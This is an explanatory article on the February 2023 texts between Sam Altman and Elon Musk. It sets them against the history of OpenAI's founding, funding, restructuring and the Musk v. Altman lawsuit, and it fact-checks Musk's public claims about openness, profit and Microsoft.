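# The February 2023 texts between Sam Altman and Elon Musk

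## Why did Altman and Musk start OpenAI together, and why did they part?

On 18 February 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, texted Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, that Musk was his hero and that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised for the hurt and added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". The exchange became public through the files of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from nonprofit to for-profit. Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that reprints technology executives' messages from public records, published it on 1 February 2026 in *The fate of civilization is at stake*.

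Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI a little over seven years before the texts. Musk left its board in February 2018, almost exactly five years before the exchange.

### The founding

In 2015 Altman worked at Y Combinator, a firm that backs and coaches start-ups. That May he proposed to Musk a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He had already discussed the idea with Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. OpenAI (2025) gave this account in its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, the source of much of the detail known about the early years. The filing is one side's version, written by lawyers to win the case, although a good part of it quotes Musk's own emails.

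In July 2015 Altman, Brockman and Musk had dinner with Ilya Sutskever, a Google research scientist, and several others. They discussed whether a new laboratory could catch up with DeepMind, Google's AI company, and then keep pace with it. By November the organisers had offered jobs to a first team. Musk met the recruits to help persuade them, then asked for a larger part in the project on condition that it was not run within Y Combinator, and the others agreed. Musk said at the time that he joined partly because he worried about the safety of AI.

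OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced its founding three days later. Fortune (2015) reported that Altman and Musk, two of its eleven co-founders, would be co-chairs, with Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory, so it had no shareholders and could not pay out profits. In its founding announcement, which Conn (2015) reposted in *OpenAI Announced*, it said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI would also seek to make its technology open source, free for anyone to use and modify, "when applicable".

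Musk doubted OpenAI's legal structure from the start. In a November 2015 email, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. The founders chose a nonprofit alone for the time being.

OpenAI adopted the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires better-than-human performance and measures it by economic work. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes AGI as matching or exceeding human ability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and notes that definitions vary. Despite these differences, Altman and Musk both used the term as if its meaning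 were settled, and both treated the question of who would control AGI as urgent.

### What Musk gave

When OpenAI launched, it announced $1 billion in commitments from backers including Musk, Altman and Amazon's cloud computing business. Musk's co-founders had proposed starting with $100 million, but he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money over the next few years.

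OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion Musk had offered to guarantee. In an October 2025 motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) used its tax filings to put the charitable contributions it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. Musk gave about $38 million, according to trial reports by Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, and Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Earlier in the lawsuit, the parties had used figures of $40 million and more. The $38 million is a little under 4 per cent of the amount he had offered to guarantee and more than a quarter of what OpenAI took in as a charity. He may well have given the larger share at the very beginning, but KTVU's description of the early nonprofit as "funded primarily by Musk", in its *Live updates* on the trial, is too strong for the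 five years as a whole.

Musk also gave indirectly, through two donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by a charity. The donor takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up legal control of the money, but may recommend where the charity sends it. Other gifts went to Y Combinator's charitable arm, which collected donations on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI's lawyers later used this to argue that Musk had never legally donated cash to OpenAI, though nobody disputed that the money came from him. He also paid rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, two years after he left the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

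### The dispute over control

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not be enough. OpenAI's researchers had found that their program for playing the video game Dota 2 kept improving as they gave it more computing power, and they saw no limit to the improvement. If the same held for AI in general, progress towards AGI would cost billions of dollars a year. In August 2017 the program beat one of the world's best players in a one-against-one match, and Musk called the win the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

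Musk and the other leading founders agreed in principle that the next step was a for-profit company, which could take money from investors as well as donors. They fell out over who would run it.

According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk asked to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and control a majority of the board, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the largest financial stake because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost him $80 billion. In September 2017 his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a Delaware company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

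Musk's testimony at trial softened this account but did not overturn it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* described a plan that would have given him a majority interest and the right to fill four seats on a board of twelve, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Four seats would not have been a majority, so the plan does not quite match what OpenAI's lawyers said about the board, perhaps because the terms changed during the talks. Musk told the jury that he had meant his majority interest to shrink quickly. Under either version, he would have started with more power than the other three founders combined.

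Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, saying that no single person should control AGI. Musk replied that he had had enough. He wrote that they could either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to build a start-up.

Roytburg recounts that on 6 November 2017, Altman and Brockman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In private notes after that meeting, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). He also conceded that Musk could correctly complain that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit, only without him. The judge quoted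 from these notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. The notes favour Musk because they cast doubt on the account that he simply lost a bid for power and left, though his own emails also cast doubt on the idea that he was only ever a donor defending a charity.

Over the same winter Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, whose car business would pay for the research. He argued that OpenAI had no chance against Google without a change of this kind. The others declined again, and Musk resigned from the board, effective 21 February 2018. In public he cited a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own growing work on AI, which was true but left out his quarrel with the others.

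OpenAI's lawyers later called Musk's departure "noisy but relatively amicable". Altman testified that it lifted the morale of employees who had disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, Ruwitch reported. But he also told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government, that people at OpenAI wondered where the money would come from and whether Musk would take revenge.

### The for-profit arm, Microsoft and ChatGPT

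OpenAI went ahead without Musk, registering a new company, OpenAI L.P., in September 2018 and announcing it in March 2019. Its unusual structure let investors and employees share in the profits up to a cap, which OpenAI set at 100 times the sum invested. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control, and the company had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement beforehand. OpenAI says that it offered Musk shares and that he declined them. Musk asked Altman to make it explicit that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

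According to corporate records, this subsidiary was created more than four years before 2023, the year given in some trial coverage, including Roytburg's article. A very large investment did take place in 2023.

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the for-profit arm in July 2019, as part of a deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and a further $2 billion over the next few years. On 23 January 2023 it announced another $10 billion, spread over several years. Altman texted Musk less than four weeks later.

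Microsoft was enthusiastic because of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Until then, OpenAI had been well known mainly to people who followed AI. ChatGPT gained users faster than almost anyone had expected and made the company famous within weeks. When Altman and Musk exchanged their texts three months later, Altman was running the most talked-about AI company. Musk had no stake in it, and had once put its chance of mattering at zero unless it changed drastically. In March 2023 he registered a rival company, xAI, in Nevada, and he announced it that July.

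OpenAI changed its legal form once more before the lawsuit reached trial. In December 2024 it proposed to release the for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after former employees and others objected. On 28 October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The change removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft held 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

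### Shivon Zilis

Shivon Zilis had close ties to both men in February 2023. She sat on OpenAI's board, and *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes her as a longtime associate of Musk. She is the mother of four of his children. She kept the relationship from Altman until the press reported in 2022 that she had children with Musk, and she stayed on the board after that. On 25 February 2023, a week after the texts, she told a friend that she had to resign because Musk's own AI effort had become well known.

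At trial, Musk's lawyers looked to her to support his account of the founders' early promises about the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers produced messages that appeared to show her keeping Musk informed of the company's decisions after he left.

### The lawsuit in dates

Musk first sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk testified that week, Zilis on 6 May and Altman on 12 May. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May, deciding that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day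 and dismissed Musk's claims.

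## What were Musk's attacks on OpenAI, and how far were they accurate?

Musk had criticised OpenAI in public, on and off, for three years before Altman told him that it hurt. His complaint barely changed. He said that OpenAI had given up its openness for money and that Microsoft had gained too much influence over it.

### Complaints from 2020 to 2022

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published an article arguing that competitiveness and the need for funding had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals. Musk responded on Twitter that "OpenAI should be more open", according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk calls for more regulation in advanced AI research*. He also called for regulation of every organisation developing advanced AI, including Tesla. In another post that year, he wrote that he had "only very limited insight" into OpenAI and that his confidence in its safety was "not high" (Fortune,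 2022).

That September, Microsoft had just announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that summer, when Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", as CNN (2020) reported. Outside developers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, an online service that returns the model's answers to their text without giving them the model itself, and WinBuzzer reported OpenAI's assurance that this access would continue. But only Microsoft could access and adapt the underlying code, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3*.

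Altman wrote to Musk privately to defend the deal as the best way to secure the billions OpenAI needed. Musk called it "hypocritical" and told him to "at least change the name". The exchange is among the trial documents Rich Stanton read for PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

Musk sometimes praised OpenAI. When its technology went into Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write code, he tweeted "Nice work by OpenAI". He also called ChatGPT "scary good" on 3 December 2022, three days after its release. Later that month, though, Musk, who had bought Twitter in late October, wrote that he had just learned that OpenAI had access to Twitter's database for training its models, and that he had paused it. He wrote that he wanted to know more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans because it had started as open source and nonprofit and "Neither are still true".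 Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* offered a simpler explanation, that Twitter was in no position to give its data away to what was now a for-profit company.

In its counterclaims, OpenAI attributed Musk's attacks to envy. It said he had declared the company doomed and "could not abide it" when ChatGPT and GPT-4 proved him wrong. Envy may well have made his later posts harsher, but it cannot account for those from 2020, when Musk was already making the same two points about openness and Microsoft and hardly anyone outside the field had heard of OpenAI.

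### The "bait and switch" text

In October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out, Musk texted Altman that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" because he had provided nearly all of its early funding. He called it "a bait and switch".

"I agree this feels bad," Altman replied. He said that OpenAI had offered Musk shares when it set up the for-profit arm, and that the offer was still open. He wrote that OpenAI had seen no alternative, given how much capital it needed and its wish to keep a way of giving AGI to humanity. Musk told the jury that the renewed offer "felt like a bribe", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He also testified that he had been asking Altman about a $10 billion investment by Microsoft, although his text, as PC Gamer prints it, mentions only the valuation.

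Musk overstated his share of OpenAI's funding. He claimed to have provided "almost all of the seed, A and most of B round funding". Those are venture capital terms for successive rounds in which investors buy shares, but Musk's money was a gift and bought him none. His gifts came to a little over a quarter of what OpenAI received as a charity up to 2020, so "almost all" could be true only of the first year or two. Microsoft's first investment in the for-profit arm was more than twenty-five times everything he gave.

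The accusation of a switch is harder to judge. OpenAI told Musk about the for-profit arm before announcing it, and says that he raised no objection. But Brockman conceded in private notes from November 2017 that the founders had not been honest with Musk. The dates of Musk's donations complicate matters for both sides. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, an Associated Press report, he gave his $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. If so, the donations ended months before he was assured in autumn 2017 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, though he kept paying rent after that. The promises that persuaded him to give most of the money would therefore have been those made at the founding.

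### The posts of 17 February and 15 March 2023

On 15 February 2023 Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that AI was a bigger risk to society than cars, planes or medicine and needed its own regulator. On 17 February he replied on Twitter to a post about OpenAI by the finance writer Genevieve Roch-Decter, as dot.LA's *How 'Open' Is OpenAI, Really?* recounts. His reply later became trial exhibit DX 1145.

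Musk wrote that OpenAI was created as an open-source nonprofit, which was why he had chosen the name, to be a counterweight to Google. He said it had since become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", which was "Not what I intended at all." In *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create*, Hetzner (2023) linked the post to Microsoft's new investment the month before and noted that Musk, with no shares or board seat, could do little about OpenAI except complain in public. Altman texted Musk the day after the post.

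Altman's appeal had no lasting effect. On 15 March, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Musk wrote in a post that became exhibit DX 1025 that he was "still confused" about how a nonprofit to which he had donated about $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion. He asked, "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?"

Musk's $30 billion figure was about right. *Elon Musk has watched Twitter plummet in value and OpenAI soar* (Mollman, 2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had been discussing a sale of existing shares that would value it at about $29 billion, roughly twice its value in 2021. But Musk overstated his donations by a factor of about 2.6 when he put them at $100 million. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt in April 2026, he conceded, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." Bloomberg Government reported that he told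 the jury he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. That is a fair point about his importance, but his post had described a donation in dollars. Mollman's article repeated the $100 million figure as fact, referring to "a donation of about $100 million".

Musk was also imprecise about what had happened to the charity. The nonprofit had created a for-profit company, which it still controlled, rather than becoming one itself. This arrangement is legal and fairly common in the United States. For example, the Mozilla Foundation, a charity, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. OpenAI was unusual in how quickly the subsidiary had outgrown its parent and how much of the profit outside investors stood to receive.

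Altman answered on the journalist Kara Swisher's podcast on 23 March. "Most of that is not true, and I think Elon knows that," he said. He denied that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, saying that Microsoft did not even have a seat on the board.

No court has decided whether Musk or Altman was right. The jury's 2026 verdict concerned only the timing of Musk's lawsuit, not the merits of his complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). But Musk's 17 February post contains four factual claims that can be checked against the documents.

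### "Created as an open source, non-profit company"

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, with a certificate of incorporation that limited it to charitable and educational purposes and ruled out private gain. Its role as a counterweight to Google is just as well documented. Musk testified that the idea grew out of an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He said he then concluded that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit.

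The commitment to open source had limits from the beginning, and Musk knew about them. The certificate promised it only where applicable, and in June 2015 Musk had agreed with Altman to keep discussing which work to release. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that "it's totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed.

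OpenAI's lawyers put even more emphasis on an email about the nonprofit structure. On 20 November 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with the two of them and Sutskever on its board. Its bylaws would require the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity, another sign that the founders never meant to publish everything. Musk replied 41 minutes later that he wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and that paying people with a mixture of Y Combinator stock and a nonprofit salary would muddle their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and it became exhibit DX 507 at trial.

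The email shows that Musk did not see a for-profit AI company as a betrayal in itself. On the stand he took the same view, accepting that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI was no exception. The email does less to undermine his narrower complaint about turning a charity into a business later, which he told the jury was "having your cake and eating it too". The founders considered his suggestion, chose a charity instead and accepted his donations on that basis. If they had followed his advice, he could have bought shares in the company from the start.

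When Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, she noted that the evidence was unclear on whether Musk had made his gifts conditional on OpenAI staying open source and nonprofit. She added that both purposes were consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. Musk was therefore right that OpenAI was founded as a charity, but he oversimplified its commitment to openness.

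### "Closed source"

This was the most accurate of the four claims. By February 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its best language models, including GPT-3 and the models behind ChatGPT, while keeping their code and weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. OpenAI still gave away some systems, such as Whisper, a speech transcription program it released in September 2022.

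GPT-4's release within a month confirmed the complaint that OpenAI was no longer open. The company published a 98-page paper about GPT-4 but withheld the model's size, its training data and details of how it built the model. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, tweeted: "I think we can call it shut on 'Open' AI". Fortune (2023) quoted him to show that the complaint was more than a personal grudge of Musk's.

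Altman later replied that OpenAI open-sourced "a lot" and would continue to, Storyboard18 reported. That was true of its smaller tools. In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss, two language models with weights that anyone could download. It had not released a language model this way since GPT-2 in 2019. The new models were weaker than the ones it sold, so Musk's criticism still applies to its leading systems. OpenAI's better defence is Sutskever's email, which shows that secrecy about advanced models was part of a plan Musk had accepted seven years earlier.

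### "Maximum-profit"

Taken literally, this was false in February 2023. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns and left any profit beyond the cap to a charity, which a company seeking maximum profit for its shareholders would not have done. Altman denied the charge himself ("We're definitely not maximum profit-seeking") and added that one could talk to Musk about some of his own ventures. In August 2018, Altman had told Musk that he did not intend to take shares in the new company because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted".

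The cap was very high, however. It was set at 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $1 billion could take out $100 billion before reaching it. Tech Policy Press noted that a return above that level would be phenomenal even compared with Silicon Valley's greatest successes. OpenAI also loosened the rule. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article about the company's structure, the cap was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. Investors were unlikely to reach the cap, so it did little to restrain OpenAI's day-to-day behaviour.

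OpenAI was becoming more commercial when Musk wrote his post. It began testing a paid subscription to ChatGPT in early February 2023. Two weeks before the post, Fortune (2023) reported that several employees had left over "cultural and strategic shifts", including a weaker emphasis on spreading AI widely. Court filings later disclosed entries from Brockman's 2017 diary, which Musk could not have known about when he wrote. Brockman had mused about becoming a billionaire and about switching to a for-profit, and had written that "making the money for us sounds great and all" (quoted in The Republic's report on the case). One founder's diary does not establish what a company is for, and OpenAI did cap investors' profits from 2019 to 2025, but the wish to get rich was present early on, alongside the mission.

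### "Effectively controlled by Microsoft"

Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI. The nonprofit's board sat at the top, and the nonprofit wholly owned the company that managed the for-profit arm. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes Microsoft's minority economic interest lower in the structure. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board alone would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman was correct that Microsoft had no seat on the board.

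However, Musk had written only that Microsoft "effectively" controlled OpenAI, and he had a case. Microsoft supplied the computing power, held the only outside licence to GPT-3's code and had just committed another $10 billion. According to press reports that January, it would take three quarters of the for-profit arm's profits until it had recovered its money, and a 49 per cent share afterwards. Fortune's article of early February described Microsoft as "virtually in charge" of OpenAI until OpenAI had paid it back, so Musk was repeating a view that had already appeared in the business press.

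The dispute over whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI was tested in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft. No company under Microsoft's control could have done that to its chief executive. Within five days, however, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. PC Gamer describes messages in which Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Bret Taylor, the board's next chair, discussed how to bring this about. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal power that Altman claimed for it, but could not use it against the wishes of both its staff and its main backer. The staff probably mattered more, since Microsoft's offer would have been worth little if they had stayed. Musk's word "controlled" and Altman's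 word "independent", which he used on the podcast, were both too strong in February 2023.

### What the October 2025 restructuring changed

The restructuring made "maximum-profit" a much fairer description than it had been when Musk wrote it. It removed the profit cap and replaced the nonprofit's claim on everything above that cap with a 26 per cent stake.

Whether that was a bad deal for the charity depends on how much OpenAI ends up earning. As an invented example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times, so that they received the first $1 trillion of profit and the charity received only the excess. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the charity would get nothing under the old rule and $130 billion under the new one. If it paid out $5 trillion, the charity would get $4 trillion under the old rule and $1.3 trillion under the new one. At about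 $1.35 trillion, the charity would get the same amount under either rule. The real terms were more complicated, but the example shows why people who expect AGI to be enormously valuable objected most strongly. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that no charity had ever transferred more value to private hands, while granting that the nonprofit had done better if one counted from its founding.

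Musk made the same accusation more briefly, writing that Altman had been "stealing a nonprofit". Quartz's *Sam Altman is tired of people questioning OpenAI's business model* reported that Altman replied that Musk had left OpenAI "for dead" and that it was now on course to become the biggest nonprofit in history. At OpenAI's valuation then of $500 billion, its foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, compared with the $86 billion held by the Gates Foundation.

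The restructuring weakened Musk's claim about Microsoft. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake is slightly larger than the foundation's, but the foundation alone appoints the directors. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and has no rights to any hardware OpenAI makes, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But Microsoft reportedly keeps about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue until a panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, and OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. These terms give Microsoft a great deal of money and some influence over OpenAI.

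The nonprofit's control is weaker than its legal powers suggest. It can replace the company's directors at any time, but almost all of its own directors also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the restructuring, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, served on the nonprofit's board alone, and a second such director was to be added within a year. The nonprofit would have been far weaker under the December 2024 proposal, which would have given it no more say than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a requirement that the mission come first in decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the December 2024 proposal, welcomed this requirement but regretted that it did not explicitly cover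 other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

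## What did the two men write, and did they mean it?

Altman wrote the first and last of the three messages, a little over 200 words in total, and Musk wrote one 25-word sentence in between. Internal Tech Emails printed all three. *2023 email*, a blog post about the court exhibits by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, wrongly described the messages as an email thread and left out Altman's final reply, the most practical part of the conversation.

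### The exchange

Altman began with an old television interview rather than the 17 February post in which Musk had called OpenAI closed, profit-seeking and controlled by Microsoft. He wrote that he had long ago seen Musk on television, "maybe 60 minutes?", talking about attacks from people who were his heroes and saying that it was "really tough". He then told Musk, "well, you're my hero and that's what it feels like when you attack openai."

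Altman conceded that OpenAI had got some things wrong, without saying which, but wrote that it had "worked incredibly hard to do the right thing". He thought it had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was heading for "unilateral control over AGI", in which one company or person alone would decide how to use it. He believed that he and Musk both thought it critical to prevent this. He closed by thanking Musk, saying he did not think OpenAI would have happened without him, and added that "it really fucking hurts when you publicly attack openai".

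In his private texts, Altman did not dispute any of the claims in Musk's post, including those about Microsoft and profits. He wrote instead about effort, gratitude and hurt. A month later, however, he told a podcast audience that most of what Musk said was untrue.

Musk replied that he heard Altman, had not intended to be hurtful and apologised for it, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". He did not withdraw any of his criticism or promise to stop, and he ended by giving a reason to continue.

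Altman agreed about the stakes and said he would love to hear what Musk thought OpenAI should be doing "differently/better". He also wrote that he could not see how attacks posted on Twitter helped the fate of civilization, though he cared less about that than about "getting to the right substance". The published exchange ends after a few lines about Tesla, without an answer from Musk, though he may have answered by phone or in another thread. His public post of 15 March repeated the complaint about the nonprofit and offered no advice.

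Altman had a point about the attacks, although Musk could have answered it. Public criticism can put pressure on governments, and three days earlier Musk had told a summit in Dubai that AI needed a regulator. But in his 17 February post he complained that OpenAI was no longer what he had intended, and did not ask for a regulator. That complaint bears on the fate of civilization only if a closed, profit-seeking company is more likely to build something dangerous, or to keep it for itself. Many people believe this, but Musk did not spell it out to Altman.

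### The television interview

Altman's guess about the programme was almost certainly right. CBS broadcast a *60 Minutes* interview with Musk on 18 March 2012, when NASA had retired the Space Shuttle and SpaceX was competing for the contract to carry astronauts in its place. As CBS News' *Space travel moves to private sector* recounts, the reporter Scott Pelley asked Musk about Neil Armstrong and Gene Cernan, who had both walked on the Moon and had gone before Congress to object to the government's reliance on private companies. "Those guys are heroes of mine, so it's really tough," Musk said. Altman used the same words, "heroes" and "really tough", in his text nearly eleven years later.

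Musk had also told Pelley that he wished the astronauts would visit and "see the hard work that we're doing here", because he thought it would change their minds. Altman was asking the same of Musk. Altman's line about working incredibly hard comes right after the comparison, and Musk might have recognised it if he remembered the interview.

Armstrong thought the programme had been unfair to him. A few months later, CBS News published an editor's note in which Pelley wrote that Musk had teared up at the mention of Armstrong, that several websites had then criticised Armstrong, and that Armstrong had written in to say CBS had described his testimony incompletely. Pelley agreed. Armstrong had told Congress he was "not confident" that newcomers could soon make their rockets safe enough, but also that he supported encouraging them. He was talking about new companies in general, not SpaceX in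 particular. The "attack" that Altman remembered was much milder than Musk's reaction suggested.

The comparison flattered both men, since it cast Musk as Armstrong and OpenAI as the young SpaceX. It fits less well because Armstrong and Musk had different objections. Armstrong doubted that inexperienced companies could do a dangerous job safely. He had put no money into SpaceX, ran no rival to it and accused nobody of breaking a promise. Musk had paid for much of OpenAI's early work and complained that it had changed its purpose. A tour of the factory might reassure someone who doubts that a rocket is safe, but showing a donor how hard people work does not address his complaint that the charity he funded has become something else.

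### Hiring from Tesla

In his last paragraph, Altman replied to a complaint that Musk must have made elsewhere. He wrote that he had "checked with our team on recruiting from tesla" and that OpenAI was doing very little of it "relative to the size of the company". He said he would still make sure it did not hurt Tesla, which he called "a super important company".

He named no one, so we can only guess which hires had annoyed Musk. The best-known person who might fit is Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who moved to Tesla in 2017 and led its AI work on self-driving cars. In early February 2023, less than two weeks before the texts, Karpathy announced that he was going back to OpenAI. The timing is suggestive, but he had left Tesla the previous July, and Altman's wording sounds more like a steady series of hires than one famous return.

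Altman's reassurance was also weaker than it sounds. If "the company" meant Tesla, he was talking about a company with well over 100,000 employees, most of whom built, sold or serviced cars. OpenAI, with a few hundred staff, could have taken a dozen engineers and called that very little, but losing them might have seriously hurt the small group that worked on AI. Still, the promise not to hurt Tesla was the only concrete thing either man offered the other that day. Altman conceded nothing specific on openness, profit or Microsoft.

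The complaint also shows that Musk was already competing with OpenAI for staff. When he introduced xAI that July, its founding team included people who had worked at OpenAI and at Tesla.

### Did Altman mean it?

The best evidence that Altman was managing Musk comes from nine days earlier. On 9 February he texted Zilis, the OpenAI board member who was close to Musk: "BTW, good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon?" He said he had been meaning to since Musk sent him a direct message about being missing from a photo of OpenAI's first day. He was thinking of saying how much he and others looked up to Musk and "how critical his early contributions to OpenAI are".

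Altman went ahead within a week. "Society underestimates how much it owes Elon for raising the collective ambition level," he posted, at a time when optimism about the future was fading. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Secretly Texted Musk’s Baby Mama for Help*, which prints both messages, calls this a "suck-up post" and says Altman "pleaded" for help. That word is too strong for a question that starts with "BTW". Still, Altman was plainly thinking about the effect of his praise before he gave it, and he asked the person best placed to predict that effect. The post as quoted does not mention OpenAI. Altman had planned to thank Musk publicly for his early help, and he gave those thanks in the private text of 18 February.

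Altman had good reasons to want Musk quiet. Musk owned Twitter and had already cut off OpenAI's access to its data. He was also a famous co-founder of OpenAI, and just after Microsoft's new investment he was saying publicly that the company had betrayed its origins.

Altman had reassured Musk before. When Musk threatened in 2017 to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI registered its for-profit arm about a year later. Altman may well have been enthusiastic when he wrote that. But Brockman's private notes from that autumn, in which he worried about making a promise that might turn out to be a lie, make it hard to take the founders' reassurances to Musk at face value.

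At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman that November, testified about a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and candour. After the dismissal, Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. The accusations concerned his dealings with his executives and board, so they do not settle whether he meant what he told Musk, but they are a reason not to believe the text merely because it is emotional.

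Altman's remarks about Musk to other people are better evidence of his sincerity. In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he told the SpaceX story again, this time remembering "some news show" on which Musk was visibly hurt. "I definitely grew up with Elon as a hero of mine," he said, and he wished Musk would look harder at OpenAI's work. He credited Musk with advancing electric cars and space travel.

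In the same conversation, Altman called Musk "a jerk on Twitter". He said he had empathy for Musk because Musk was "really stressed about AGI safety", but he was sure that "some other motivations" were involved. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his 'hero' Elon Musk is 'obviously attacking'* (2023) dates the episode's release to 25 March. Prakash's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (2023) reports that two days earlier Altman had also called Musk a jerk on Kara Swisher's podcast, while granting that Musk cared about the future of humanity.

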